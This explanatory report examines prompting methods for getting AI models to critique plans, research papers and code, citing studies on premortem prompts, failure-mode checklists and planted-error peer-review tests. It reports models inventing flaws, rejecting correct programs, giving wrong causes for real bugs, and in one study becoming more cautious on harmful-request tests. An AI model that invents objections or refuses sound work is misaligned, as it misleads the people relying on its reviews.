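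The researchers compared three procedures. In the baseline, the model got the task, the rules of the kitchen and an instruction to keep track of where things were. In the second, it wrote a plan the same way, then got the draft back with a list of common errors to look for and corrected it. In the third, which they call *counterfactual foresight*, they told the model to imagine the effects of each step before committing to it, check for hazards and revise the step if necessary. The table gives the average number of failures per plan.

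| Model | Baseline | Review of a finished draft | Checks before each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |

Checking each step reduced failures in every model. The averages in the table imply that GPT-5.4's failures fell by 2.05 per plan, but the paper's statistical test estimates a fall of 1.48, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.97. The two figures conflict, although both are large improvements.

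The wording of the prompt may not explain the whole drop in failures. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort for the baseline and at high effort with the checks, and Claude had extended thinking switched on only with the checks. The other four models kept the same settings throughout. Failures still fell by 56% for DeepSeek and 41% for Gemini, so the checks seem to help some models without extra reasoning effort. Failures fell much less for Qwen and Llama.

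Lu and colleagues also tested parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Hazard checks alone halved the latent failures, from 1.11 to 0.55 per plan. Telling the model only to track the state of the kitchen left them at 1.13, although it greatly reduced the failures that stop a plan at once. A model told only in general terms to think ahead may therefore miss the problems that matter most, which is a reason to name the failures it should look for.

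Asking a model to look for errors in a finished draft is closest to what the clinic's manager would ask for, but it didn't reliably improve the plans, and three of the six models produced worse ones. The models had to output only the corrected plan, without explanations, so it's hard to say whether they misjudged the draft or spotted real problems and fixed them badly.

In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied harmful answers rather than faulty plans. Their prompt has a model list the harms its answer could cause, work out the consequences of those harms, and then write an answer that avoids them. They also trained models to do this, but the prompt alone is closer to what a user could try.

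One test used 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, the kind a professional's code of ethics would forbid helping with. Three other models rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. The baselines were the request on its own, an instruction to reason before answering, and an explicit safety instruction.

| Prompt | Gemma 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.12 |
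| Reason before answering | 3.23 | 3.50 | 2.91 |
| Safety instruction | 2.82 | 2.64 | 2.39 |
| List harms first | 2.38 | 2.17 | 2.02 |

Listing harms first worked best for all three models. Reasoning in general helped only one of them, so the improvement probably came from what the models reasoned about. But every request in this test was harmful, so a model that had merely become more cautious would also have scored well. Kim and colleagues tried to guard against excessive caution with a version of their training that penalised refusals of harmless requests.

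Despite its name, the "premortem reasoning" method asks about *potential* harms, and the kitchen prompt asked what each step would do. Both are closer to "What could go wrong?" than to "It has failed. Why?" They suggest that thinking about failure can improve a model's own work, but neither tests the effect of telling the model that the failure has already happened.

### A failure story for either plan

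Suppose the manager writes, "It is a year after the switch to texts, and missed appointments are no lower than before. Explain why." Here is an invented reply to the flawed version:

"The patients who tried texts first were organised and would have turned up anyway. When the clinic moved everyone else over, the messages went to people who had been missing 12% of their appointments and kept missing them."

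And here is one to the sound version:

"Patients read the first text because it was new. By spring the texts were arriving among delivery updates and pharmacy offers, and many patients had stopped opening them. Patients who would have rebooked during a phone call meant to do it later and forgot."

The second reply is at least as vivid as the first, and it might come true. Nothing in the randomised study contradicts it, because the clinic followed each patient for only one appointment. But the second reply applies equally well to the flawed version, and only the first, about how patients came to get texts, identifies a difference between the two studies.

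If missed appointments were no lower after a year, the second reply would be a reasonable explanation. But a good explanation of an imagined failure can make the failure seem likely. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of research on how people judge past events, describes how hard it is to recover the uncertainty one felt before learning an outcome. People can also mistake the ease of understanding an outcome for evidence that it was likely all along. A premortem prompt is designed to make a failure easy to understand, so the manager may come away strongly expecting texts to fail, even though the failure was an assumption in her own prompt.

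### Likelihoods and rankings need outside evidence

A model may attach numbers to its story, such as "a 60% chance that patients stop reading the texts". After a premortem prompt, such a figure is easy to misread, because it may mean that 60% of *failures* would have this cause. The chance that the plan fails for this reason is

*P*(failure from this cause) = *P*(failure) × *P*(this cause | failure)

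where the last term is the chance that this is the main cause, given that the plan has failed. If the plan has a 5% chance of failing, a cause behind 60% of failures has a 3% chance of sinking it. If the plan has a 40% chance of failing, the figure is 24%. The premortem prompt sets the chance of failure to 100% for the sake of the exercise, so the answer can't reveal what it really is.

The 60% also has no obvious source. The manager gave the model no data on how patients respond to a tenth or twentieth text, so unless the model can cite some, its number is a guess. For better evidence, she could ask other clinics that made the same switch, which may know whether missed appointments rose again later. She could also send a test message to 200 patients and count how many messages fail to arrive. She would learn more about the state of her records from that count than from any estimate by the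 model.

The same applies to rankings. MITRE's *Premortem*, a worksheet for teams, has people describe the failure first, then list every cause they can think of, and pick out the most likely ones only in the last step. This order suits prompts too, because it keeps the first cause that comes to mind from becoming the top risk. But the last step depends on what the people in the room know. If a model ranks "patients ignore the texts" above "out-of-date numbers", the manager has two things to look into, but she shouldn't treat the order as a finding.

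### Asking for a cause, a sign and a fact

A premortem prompt is more useful if it asks for something the manager can check. She could write:

"Suppose that a year after the switch to texts, missed appointments haven't fallen. List the possible causes. For each one, give the first sign the clinic could observe and a fact that would rule it out. If the details I've given already rule a cause out, say so."

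None of the studies above tested this wording. It keeps the imagined failure but allows the answer that a cause doesn't apply. The table gives illustrative answers.

| Cause | First observable sign | Fact that would rule it out | Flawed version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised patients chose texts, and texts work no better than calls | Patients who move from calls to texts still miss about 12% | The clinic assigned reminders at random | Still possible | Ruled out |
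| Mobile numbers are out of date | Messages fail to arrive in the first week | Staff have recently confirmed the numbers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Patients stop reading the texts | Missed appointments rise among patients who have had several | Patients elsewhere still respond after many texts | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column is the main gain over the failure story. For the sound version, a careful model would rule out the first cause and leave the manager with two practical questions. For the flawed version, that cause remains open, and she already knows the fact that would settle it.

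The observable sign is useful when she can't rule out a cause in advance. If she launches the service, she can follow the patients who used to get calls, and a rate that stays near 12% would be a sign within weeks that her figures were misleading. She can't check a cause that has no observable sign and no fact that could rule it out, such as "the clinic wasn't ready for change", even if it sounds convincing.

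## Naming the failure modes to look for

A premortem prompt leaves open which failure modes the model covers. The user can instead name them, as in "Check for self-selected groups, small samples and missing costs."

### Separate checks instead of one judgement

"Find problems with my plan" lets a model choose what to look at and when to stop. It could point out outdated mobile numbers and never address how the clinic made its comparison. "Check how patients ended up in each group" directs the model to a particular fact, and the manager can see at once whether the reply addresses it. The table gives invented replies.

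| Request | Reply to the flawed version | Reply to the sound version |
|---|---|---|
| "Find problems with my plan." | "Some mobile numbers may be out of date." | "Some mobile numbers may be out of date." |
| "Check for bias." | "Some bias is possible, so treat the figures with care." | "Some bias is possible, so treat the figures with care." |
| "Check how patients ended up in each group." | "They volunteered for texts, so the groups may differ in other ways." | "The clinic assigned them at random, so the comparison is fair." |

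"Bias" names a failure, but the term is so broad that a model can say yes to it about almost any study. The last request works better because answering it requires a fact that differs between the two versions. It also doesn't presuppose a flaw, unlike "Explain how self-selection distorted the figures." If the manager forgot to say how patients came to get texts, the right answer is that the plan leaves this out, which is also worth knowing.

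A list can come from the user or from the model. A user can include things the model wouldn't have thought of, such as a mistake the clinic made in an earlier study. But a manager who knew enough to write "self-selected groups" would probably have noticed the volunteers herself. Other users can ask the model: "List the ways a comparison like this can mislead, then check each one." Kim and colleagues' harm lists came from the model and made answers less harmful. But a model's own list may have the same gaps as its ordinary review.

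### One sentence against 978 lines

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues measured how much detailed instructions help a model find errors in research papers. They made four copies each of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. They left one copy of each paper unchanged and had a model plant errors in the other three. The 357 planted errors included mistakes in citations, numbers and mathematics, as well as more general faults.

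Some of the errors were subtle and others blatant. One altered abstract gave the number of dwarf galaxies as 140, although the paper's table listed 14. Another paper reported that a 200-fold speed-up had cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy gave the new time as 6 minutes, which doesn't fit the other two numbers.

The simplest prompt was one sentence that asked for a report "as if you were a journal referee" (an expert who reviews a paper before publication). The researchers compiled the longest, at 978 lines, from the instructions for Skepthical, their reviewing system, which divides a paper among several specialised models. They also wrote a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error and gave a brief example of each. The table shows the share of planted errors that three models detected with each prompt.

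| Model and field | One sentence | Short list (471 words) | Long prompt (978 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

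The long prompt did significantly better than the single sentence in five of the six cases. The exception was GPT-5.5 on astrophysics, which gained less than one point. The choice of model still mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt found more errors in both fields than Gemini did with the 978-line prompt.

The gains were largest for errors that a model might not look for unless told to. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt raised Claude's detection of citation errors from 13.3% to 57.8%, but its detection of general faults only from 66.7% to 68.9%. When simply asked for a referee report, Claude apparently doesn't check a paper's claims about earlier work against its own knowledge of that work, but it could do so for many of the citation errors in these papers when the prompt included that instruction.

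Three other models decided by majority vote whether each review had identified the planted error. One of the researchers made the same judgments for a single paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the percentages may be slightly too high.

### Names or instructions

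Besides naming failures, the long prompt tells the model how to search, for example by matching every mention of a figure, table or result to the thing itself. The short list leaves most of this out but still accounts for most of the improvement. Going from one sentence to the short list raised detection by 8 to 16 points in astrophysics and by 12 to 38 in machine learning. Going from the short list to the long prompt usually made little difference. Only Gemini on astrophysics gained a lot, while GPT-5.5 on astrophysics did 7.6 points worse. Getting useful criticism may therefore not require pages of instructions.

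However, both prompts named the kinds of error that the researchers had planted, and some of the matches are very close. For example, Skepthical's instructions include a search for "phantom evidence", meaning results that a paper mentions but doesn't contain, and one of the planted errors was a remark about "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere in the paper. The instructions also warn against sweeping generalisations, which the researchers planted too. Although the researchers fixed Skepthical's prompts before the astrophysics papers came out and didn't adjust them to the results, the same team chose both the failures to name and the errors to plant.

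A manager who doesn't know what is wrong with her plan can't write a list that fits so well, so the gains in the table are closer to what she could expect from a good list than from an average one.

### A list can change what a model does

The effect was larger for Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and open files. With the same model and tools, replacing the one-sentence prompt with the long one raised detection from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning.

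Records of the astrophysics runs suggest why. With a one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read the paper and replied without writing any code, although it could have. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check calculations. The tools didn't help without such instructions, and with the one-sentence prompt it found fewer errors than the same model did in a single reply without tools.

Even with the long prompt, Claude Code never opened any of the cited papers, though it had access to them. It found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which always retrieves the papers it checks, found 46.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

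Skepthical's misses also show a weakness of naming a failure mode but letting a model choose which instances to check. For each paper, one model selects the most important claims that rest on a citation, and another compares them with the source. When the citation check missed an error, it was usually because the first model hadn't selected that claim. The same was true of the check on numbers.

For a short plan, the manager can avoid this by naming the claim as well as the failure: "Check whether the 6% and 12% come from comparable groups of patients, and quote the sentence that supports your answer." The quotation at least shows that the model found the relevant passage.

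### What happened to false flags

A list would be less useful if it also added many mistaken objections to the review. Zubeldia and colleagues measured this on the clean copies. Their false-positive rate is the percentage of a model's flags on the 15 clean papers in a field that were clearly false, not the percentage of sound papers that the model flagged.

The distinction matters because reviewers nearly always find something to say. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 clean machine-learning papers, or almost nine per paper. If any flag counted as a false alarm, its false-alarm rate would probably be near 100%. But many of the flags may have been correct, because real papers have flaws. The researchers' figure is therefore closer to one minus precision, and it can't go into the formula for sensitivity.

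| Model and field | False flags, one sentence | False flags, short list | False flags, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |

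The short list raised the share of false flags in every row. The long prompt raised it in four rows and lowered it in two. The best argument for writing detailed instructions is that in astrophysics they seem to have prevented many of the mistakes the short list caused. They didn't have this effect in machine learning, except perhaps for GPT-5.5.

The share of flags that are false can rise even when their number falls. When GPT-5.5 got the long prompt for the machine-learning papers, its flags on the clean copies fell from 131 to 69, and the false ones fell from 12 to 9. The share rose only because the total fell faster. On the altered copies of the same papers, its detection rate rose from 63.9% to 81.1%. If the model had only become quicker to object, it should have raised more flags, so the list seems to have made its criticism more accurate. This is one model in one field, though, and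 the researchers don't give such counts for every case.

Half of the false flags were about mathematics. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. A prompt that names mathematical errors makes a model look for them even in papers that may have none, and models often seem to misjudge what they find.

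All these shares are less certain than the detection rates. Deciding whether a review mentions a known error is fairly easy, and the judging models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or above. For general flags on clean papers, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58, and no person checked the results.

### Errors in reasoning

Most of the planted errors described so far contradict something else on the page or in the literature. In the clinic example, however, both percentages are correct, and the mistake is in what the manager concludes from them.

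Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted errors of this type in papers about AI. They treat a paper's method as producing results, which support conclusions, which in turn support a main finding. They had a model break one of these links at a time. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause, as the manager does when she says that texts halved missed appointments among volunteers. Others reversed cause and effect, removed the conditions under which a finding held, or weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion.

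The researchers then compared automatic reviews of the original and the altered papers. If the reviewing systems had detected the broken reasoning, reviews of the altered papers should on average have been more negative, with lower scores and more comments on soundness. None of these measures changed significantly. Because the comparison used averages, a few reviews could have mentioned the planted error without affecting the result. The systems tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

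*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 of these altered papers and checked directly whether a review listed the planted error as a weakness. Its system, also called ProReviewer, keeps a log while it reads, which is in effect a checklist that the model makes up as it goes along. The system records the claims of the paper under review, marks each one as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and adds unresolved questions. It can change these entries later, and each criticism in the final review has to cite one.

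ProReviewer detected 27% of the errors. The best of the other systems detected 21%, although it used a model about 50 times as large. The log may well have helped, but Fang and colleagues had also trained their model to work this way, and the other systems differed in many respects. All the detection rates are low. Stronger models might do better, but the log didn't make a small model reliable at finding faulty reasoning.

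Fang and colleagues examined 150 errors that ProReviewer had missed, 50 each from altered results, conclusions and findings. When the error was in a result, the system had often accepted the text's claim without comparing it with the altered number in the table. The hardest cases among the findings were the 12 in which "A causes B" had become "B causes A". The review hinted at the problem in only three of them.

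In 44% of the cases where ProReviewer missed an altered conclusion, it had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the review. For one paper, it marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but in the review it criticized only missing comparisons and too few experiments on the method's components.

A list can help with this if the prompt asks for an answer to every item, including those that raise no concern, because the model then doesn't have to drop one finding in favour of another. The manager would get "self-selected groups: yes" even if the model ranked the cost of the text service higher. Nobody has tested this on ProReviewer's missed errors, but Fang and colleagues conclude that better selection from the log could recover some of them without further investigation.

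### What isn't there

A model that reads a paper sentence by sentence can notice a wrong number, but nothing in the text points to a deleted sentence. Litvak (2026) tested both kinds of error in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* He worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that covered statistics, measurement, causation and how far results generalise.

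The models found nearly all of his first set of errors, so he had to make the test harder by deleting parts of the papers, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. He then ran the papers through several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and through two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71 out of 100. Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, found the fewest, 30.

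Seven errors, all omissions, escaped every system. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and also whether they had registered their plans in advance. Without these details, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful referee would ask about them.

Naming failure modes may help most with omissions, because a list can include things the text never mentions. The question "Does the paper say that it reports every measure?" has a clear answer even when the paper contains no such statement. If the clinic's manager gives a model only the two percentages, asking how patients ended up in each group should reveal that this information is missing.

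This is only a plausible guess, because Litvak didn't compare prompts. He also mentions *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether models can identify what has been removed from a document. They did badly even when they had both the original and the shortened version, which is a reason not to expect too much. But a list only requires the model to check for particular things, which is easier than noticing that something is missing.

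### Pooling several models' findings

Litvak's systems often found different errors. The best single system caught 71 of the 100, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93.

Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, though Litvak says he could have explored this further. The benefit seems to come from using different models. Zubeldia and colleagues found something similar when they compared Skepthical with Claude Code under the long prompt. These were two of the best systems in astrophysics, but they agreed on which citation and numerical errors to report hardly more often than chance would predict. A second opinion from a different company's model is therefore probably more useful than running the first model again.

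Pooling has a drawback that Litvak's headline number doesn't reflect. He didn't measure invented flaws or check comments that weren't about planted errors. The 11 systems in his results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, compared with 512 from the best system alone. Finding the extra 22 errors would have meant searching through more than 300 comments per paper. Pooling also collects every model's mistaken objections, so unless someone filters the results, it raises the detection rate much as a lower threshold does.

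A model doesn't need to make a large number of comments to detect errors well. GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors with 704 comments when it answered without extended reasoning, and 71 errors with 512 comments when it used extended reasoning. The difference of five errors could be chance, but the additional comments didn't increase the number of errors caught.

Skepthical shows some of what filtering can achieve. It combines models from three companies and checks many of their claims with code or against the cited papers. It detected 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word list did about as well in a single reply, at 68.9% and 76.1%. But 17.1% and 21.4% of GPT-5.5's flags on clean papers were false, compared with 2.8% and 4.0% of Skepthical's. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, and its main advantage was fewer false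 flags. The short list is a much cheaper choice for someone who can easily recognise a bad objection.

### Flaws that aren't on the list

A model that works through a list may miss more of the errors that the list doesn't cover. The astrophysics results show signs of this. The short list's fourth item was consistency, but the errors that the researchers classed as general also included typos, broken references and exaggerated claims. With the short list, detection of these general errors fell from 26.7% to 11.1% for Gemini, from 44.4% to 33.3% for Claude Code and from 48.8% to 44.4% for Claude, but rose slightly for GPT-5.5. Each figure is based on about 45 errors, and in machine learning detection mostly rose, so the drops could be partly due to chance.

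The long prompt had a clearer effect on the clean papers, where it roughly halved the number of flags about general issues. Those flags were hardly ever wrong. A list of failure modes can therefore replace reliable comments with less reliable ones about the items on the list.

It also helps to have the model read the whole text without a narrow task. Skepthical has a separate part for mathematics, but that part found only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors reported in its reviews of the astrophysics papers. The models that read each paper for general problems found most of the others. The manager could likewise ask an open question in one conversation and give the list in another. If she puts both in the same prompt, the list may influence the answer to the open question.

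### Which flaws matter most

A checklist doesn't show which problems matter most. A "yes" for self-selected groups looks the same as a "yes" for missing costs, but the first removes the evidence for the clinic's plan, while the second means that somebody has to look up a price. Models don't reliably correct for this. In the machine-learning papers, the systems found 71% of the subtle general errors, which were mostly typos and the like, but only 45% of the errors one level more serious, which included methods that didn't match the results.

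One possible fix is to ask the model to judge like an expert. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared an ordinary reviewing prompt with an "expert" one on 600 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The expert prompt stressed matters such as the importance of the research, alternative explanations, and whether the evidence fits the claims. They sorted the criticisms in the model's reviews and in the human reviews of the same papers by topic and by how they were argued.

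| Measure | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criticisms about ideas, framing or significance | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Share of questions that guide a revision | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The expert prompt moved the model only slightly towards the larger issues that human reviewers raise. It mainly changed the form of the criticism, which now included far more explicit reasoning than human reviewers use. The model's questions also became less helpful for improving the paper. A reader could easily mistake the added reasoning for better judgement.

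The study measured what kinds of criticism the reviews contained but did not measure whether the criticism was correct. Its main results come from Gemma3-27B, a fairly small model that both wrote the reviews and classified them. When a person checked the model's labels for whether a criticism included reasoning, the agreement was only 0.31 (1 would be perfect), so the size of the jump in argument depth is doubtful.

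A more specific request may work better than "judge like an expert". The manager could ask which of the listed problems would change her decision if true. For the flawed version, self-selection should rank first. The studies of paper review didn't test this question, but it at least gives the model a standard to rank by.

### Planted errors and real ones

Every detection rate in these studies depends on which errors the researchers planted. Litvak's models found nearly all the errors at first, but missed at least 29 when he made the errors harder. A model that finds 70% of planted errors therefore won't necessarily find 70% of the flaws in someone's plan.

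Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones in one respect. When somebody changes a number in an abstract, the original number usually remains elsewhere in the paper and contradicts it. An author who misunderstands her own study tends to repeat the mistake throughout. The clinic's manager, for example, describes the volunteers, reports the percentages and recommends texts without contradicting herself.

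Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers either. Litvak spread his errors evenly across categories, and he notes that the ones models miss could be the most frequent or the most serious. He suggests estimating the true numbers from how often models miss each type, but this fails for errors that no system detects. *FLAWS* (2025), an earlier test with planted errors in machine-learning papers, has the same problem. According to Zubeldia and colleagues, it also lacked clean papers for counting false flags.

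These doubts are less serious when comparing two prompts, since the same errors affect both. The short list's advantage over a single sentence appeared in two fields and with every model, so it probably doesn't depend on a few odd examples. It is still unknown how much of that advantage remains when the list's author didn't have the flaw in mind.

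## When the model invents flaws

Naming failure modes directs a model to specific kinds of flaws. Some requests also imply that the work has flaws, even when it is sound.

### Requests that take a flaw for granted

"Find the bug in this code" presupposes that there is a bug. Similarly, if a user writes "Give five weaknesses of my plan" and the plan for the clinic's randomised study has only two worth mentioning, the model has to make up the other three or list trivial ones. A form can have the same effect without any critical wording. If a developer's software requires the model to fill in a box labelled "Correction", the model has to correct even plans that need no correction.

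The resulting objections can be bad in different ways. The table gives invented examples for the sound version of the clinic's plan.

| Kind of objection | Example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The gap could easily be chance." | It is nearly five standard errors |
| Trivial complaint | "The plan says 'texts' in one place and 'text messages' in another." | True, but irrelevant to the decision |
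| Made-up requirement | "The plan doesn't show that texts improve patients' health." | The manager only claimed that they cut missed appointments |
| Exaggerated concern | "Some patients have no mobile phone, so keep calling everyone." | The clinic could call only those patients |

False claims and made-up requirements are invented flaws. Trivial complaints and exaggerated concerns overstate the importance of something real, so checking the facts won't expose them. A made-up requirement can also pass a fact check, because the plan doesn't mention patients' health, so the manager has to ask who required it to.

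### Correct code that models rejected

Programming is a good place to count invented flaws, because tests can show whether a program works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired each of more than 700 short Python tasks from three standard collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked five models to judge whether each program met its written requirement without running it.

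They used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked the model to explain its answer. The fullest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The paper counts "correct" as the positive result, so it calls rejected correct code a "false negative" and accepted buggy code a "false positive". This report calls the first a false alarm and the second a missed flaw. The first table shows the false-alarm rates for the two larger collections, in per cent.

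| Correct programs rejected | HumanEval: verdict | HumanEval: verdict, explanation | HumanEval: verdict, explanation, fix | MBPP: verdict | MBPP: verdict, explanation | MBPP: verdict, explanation, fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
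| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

The second shows how many of the buggy programs the models accepted.

| Buggy programs accepted | HumanEval: verdict | HumanEval: verdict, explanation | HumanEval: verdict, explanation, fix | MBPP: verdict | MBPP: verdict, explanation | MBPP: verdict, explanation, fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
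| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | near 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The fullest prompt produced more false alarms and fewer missed bugs than the shortest one for every model in both collections. On QuixBugs, the smallest collection, false alarms also rose for every model, from 35% to 60% for GPT-4o and from 40% to 62.5% for Mistral. Missed bugs were more common there, and Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs with the shortest prompt.

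A lower threshold for objecting would explain most of this. On HumanEval, the fullest prompt cut GPT-4o's missed bugs from 4 to 0 but raised its rejections of correct programs from 43 to 120, or about 19 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. By a rough calculation, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 2.6 to 2.1 and its threshold fell from −0.6 to −1.7.

The models also invented flaws without being prompted to. Even with the shortest prompt, each model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in every collection.

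### Why the longer prompts had this effect

The fullest prompt opens with a neutral question rather than a direct request for flaws, and a model that answers "yes" has nothing more to write. But the remaining instructions all cover what to do after a "no", which may suggest that "no" is the expected answer. "Find the bug" would presumably push a model harder toward reporting flaws, but Jin and Chen didn't test it.

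GPT-4o's false alarms also more than doubled on HumanEval and MBPP with the second prompt, which asked for an explanation of either answer, so a hint of this kind can't explain the increase. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the model hadn't written any reasoning that could have misled it. Apparently the request for an explanation alone made GPT-4o more likely to reject a program. Perhaps it has learned from code reviews in which people mostly write explanations when something is wrong, but that is a guess. Mistral instead rejected fewer correct programs in all three collections.

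The increase seems solid for GPT-4o but doubtful for Gemini. Jin and Chen report a second set of rates for the fullest prompt, as the baseline for a filter they tested. GPT-4o's rates are similar to those in the table, at 70.7% for HumanEval and 88.7% for MBPP. Gemini's are only 25.0% and 30.1%, slightly lower than its rates with the shortest prompt.

Each prompt also had only one wording, and a few of the "invented" flaws may have been real. Jin and Chen point out that a task description can have several reasonable readings, and that a reference program follows only one. The models are fairly old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

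### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs according to the main reason given. In almost half (48.2%), the reason was an alleged error in the program's logic, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% on a nonexistent mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about speed, style or rounding were rare.

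Most of the objections were therefore false claims or made-up requirements, and few were trivial complaints. Trivial complaints may have been rare because the question was whether a program met its requirement, and a badly named variable is hardly a reason to say that it doesn't. A question like "What's wrong with my code?" leaves more room for them.

Boundary mistakes are common in real programs, and Jin and Chen suggest that models invent them by treating how common they are as proof that the program at hand has one. Reviews of research have stock objections too, such as "the sample is too small" and "correlation isn't causation". A model could easily raise either against the clinic's randomised study because they fit so many other studies.

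Sometimes the explanation shows that a flaw was invented. GPT-4o contradicted its own verdict in 61 responses, and in 93% of these it answered "no" and then explained why the code was fine. Gemini contradicted itself in 147 responses, but 88% of these were a "yes" followed by a list of defects. GPT-4o also sorted these responses, so the counts are approximate. Still, a reader can safely discard a "no" if the explanation doesn't name a fault.

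An invented cause for a real flaw is harder to notice. When models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the visible symptom over 90% of the time but the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and collection. In one program meant to count the digits of a number, the loop stopped at 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation correctly described the counts as wrong but gave the cause as missing logic rather than a single wrong value. A programmer who believed it might have rewritten the whole function.

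### Stating the requirements before the audit

Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code *overcorrection*. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), they tested two prompts that were meant to reduce it and that don't ask for a fix.

In the *two-phase audit*, the model first lists what the requirement obliges the program to do. It then checks the code against each obligation, marks it "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", and decides whether the code meets all the essential ones. In the *behavioural comparison*, the model summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two point by point.

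The paper reports the share of correct programs that each model accepted. The table converts this into false-alarm rates, in per cent.

| Model and collection | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation, fix | Two-phase audit | Behavioural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 47.6 | 89.0 | 28.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36.3 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 37.5 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
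| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 40.9 | 47.0 | 32.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 33.5 | 38.5 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 27.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 22.0 | 33.0 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 43.1 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QuixBugs | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

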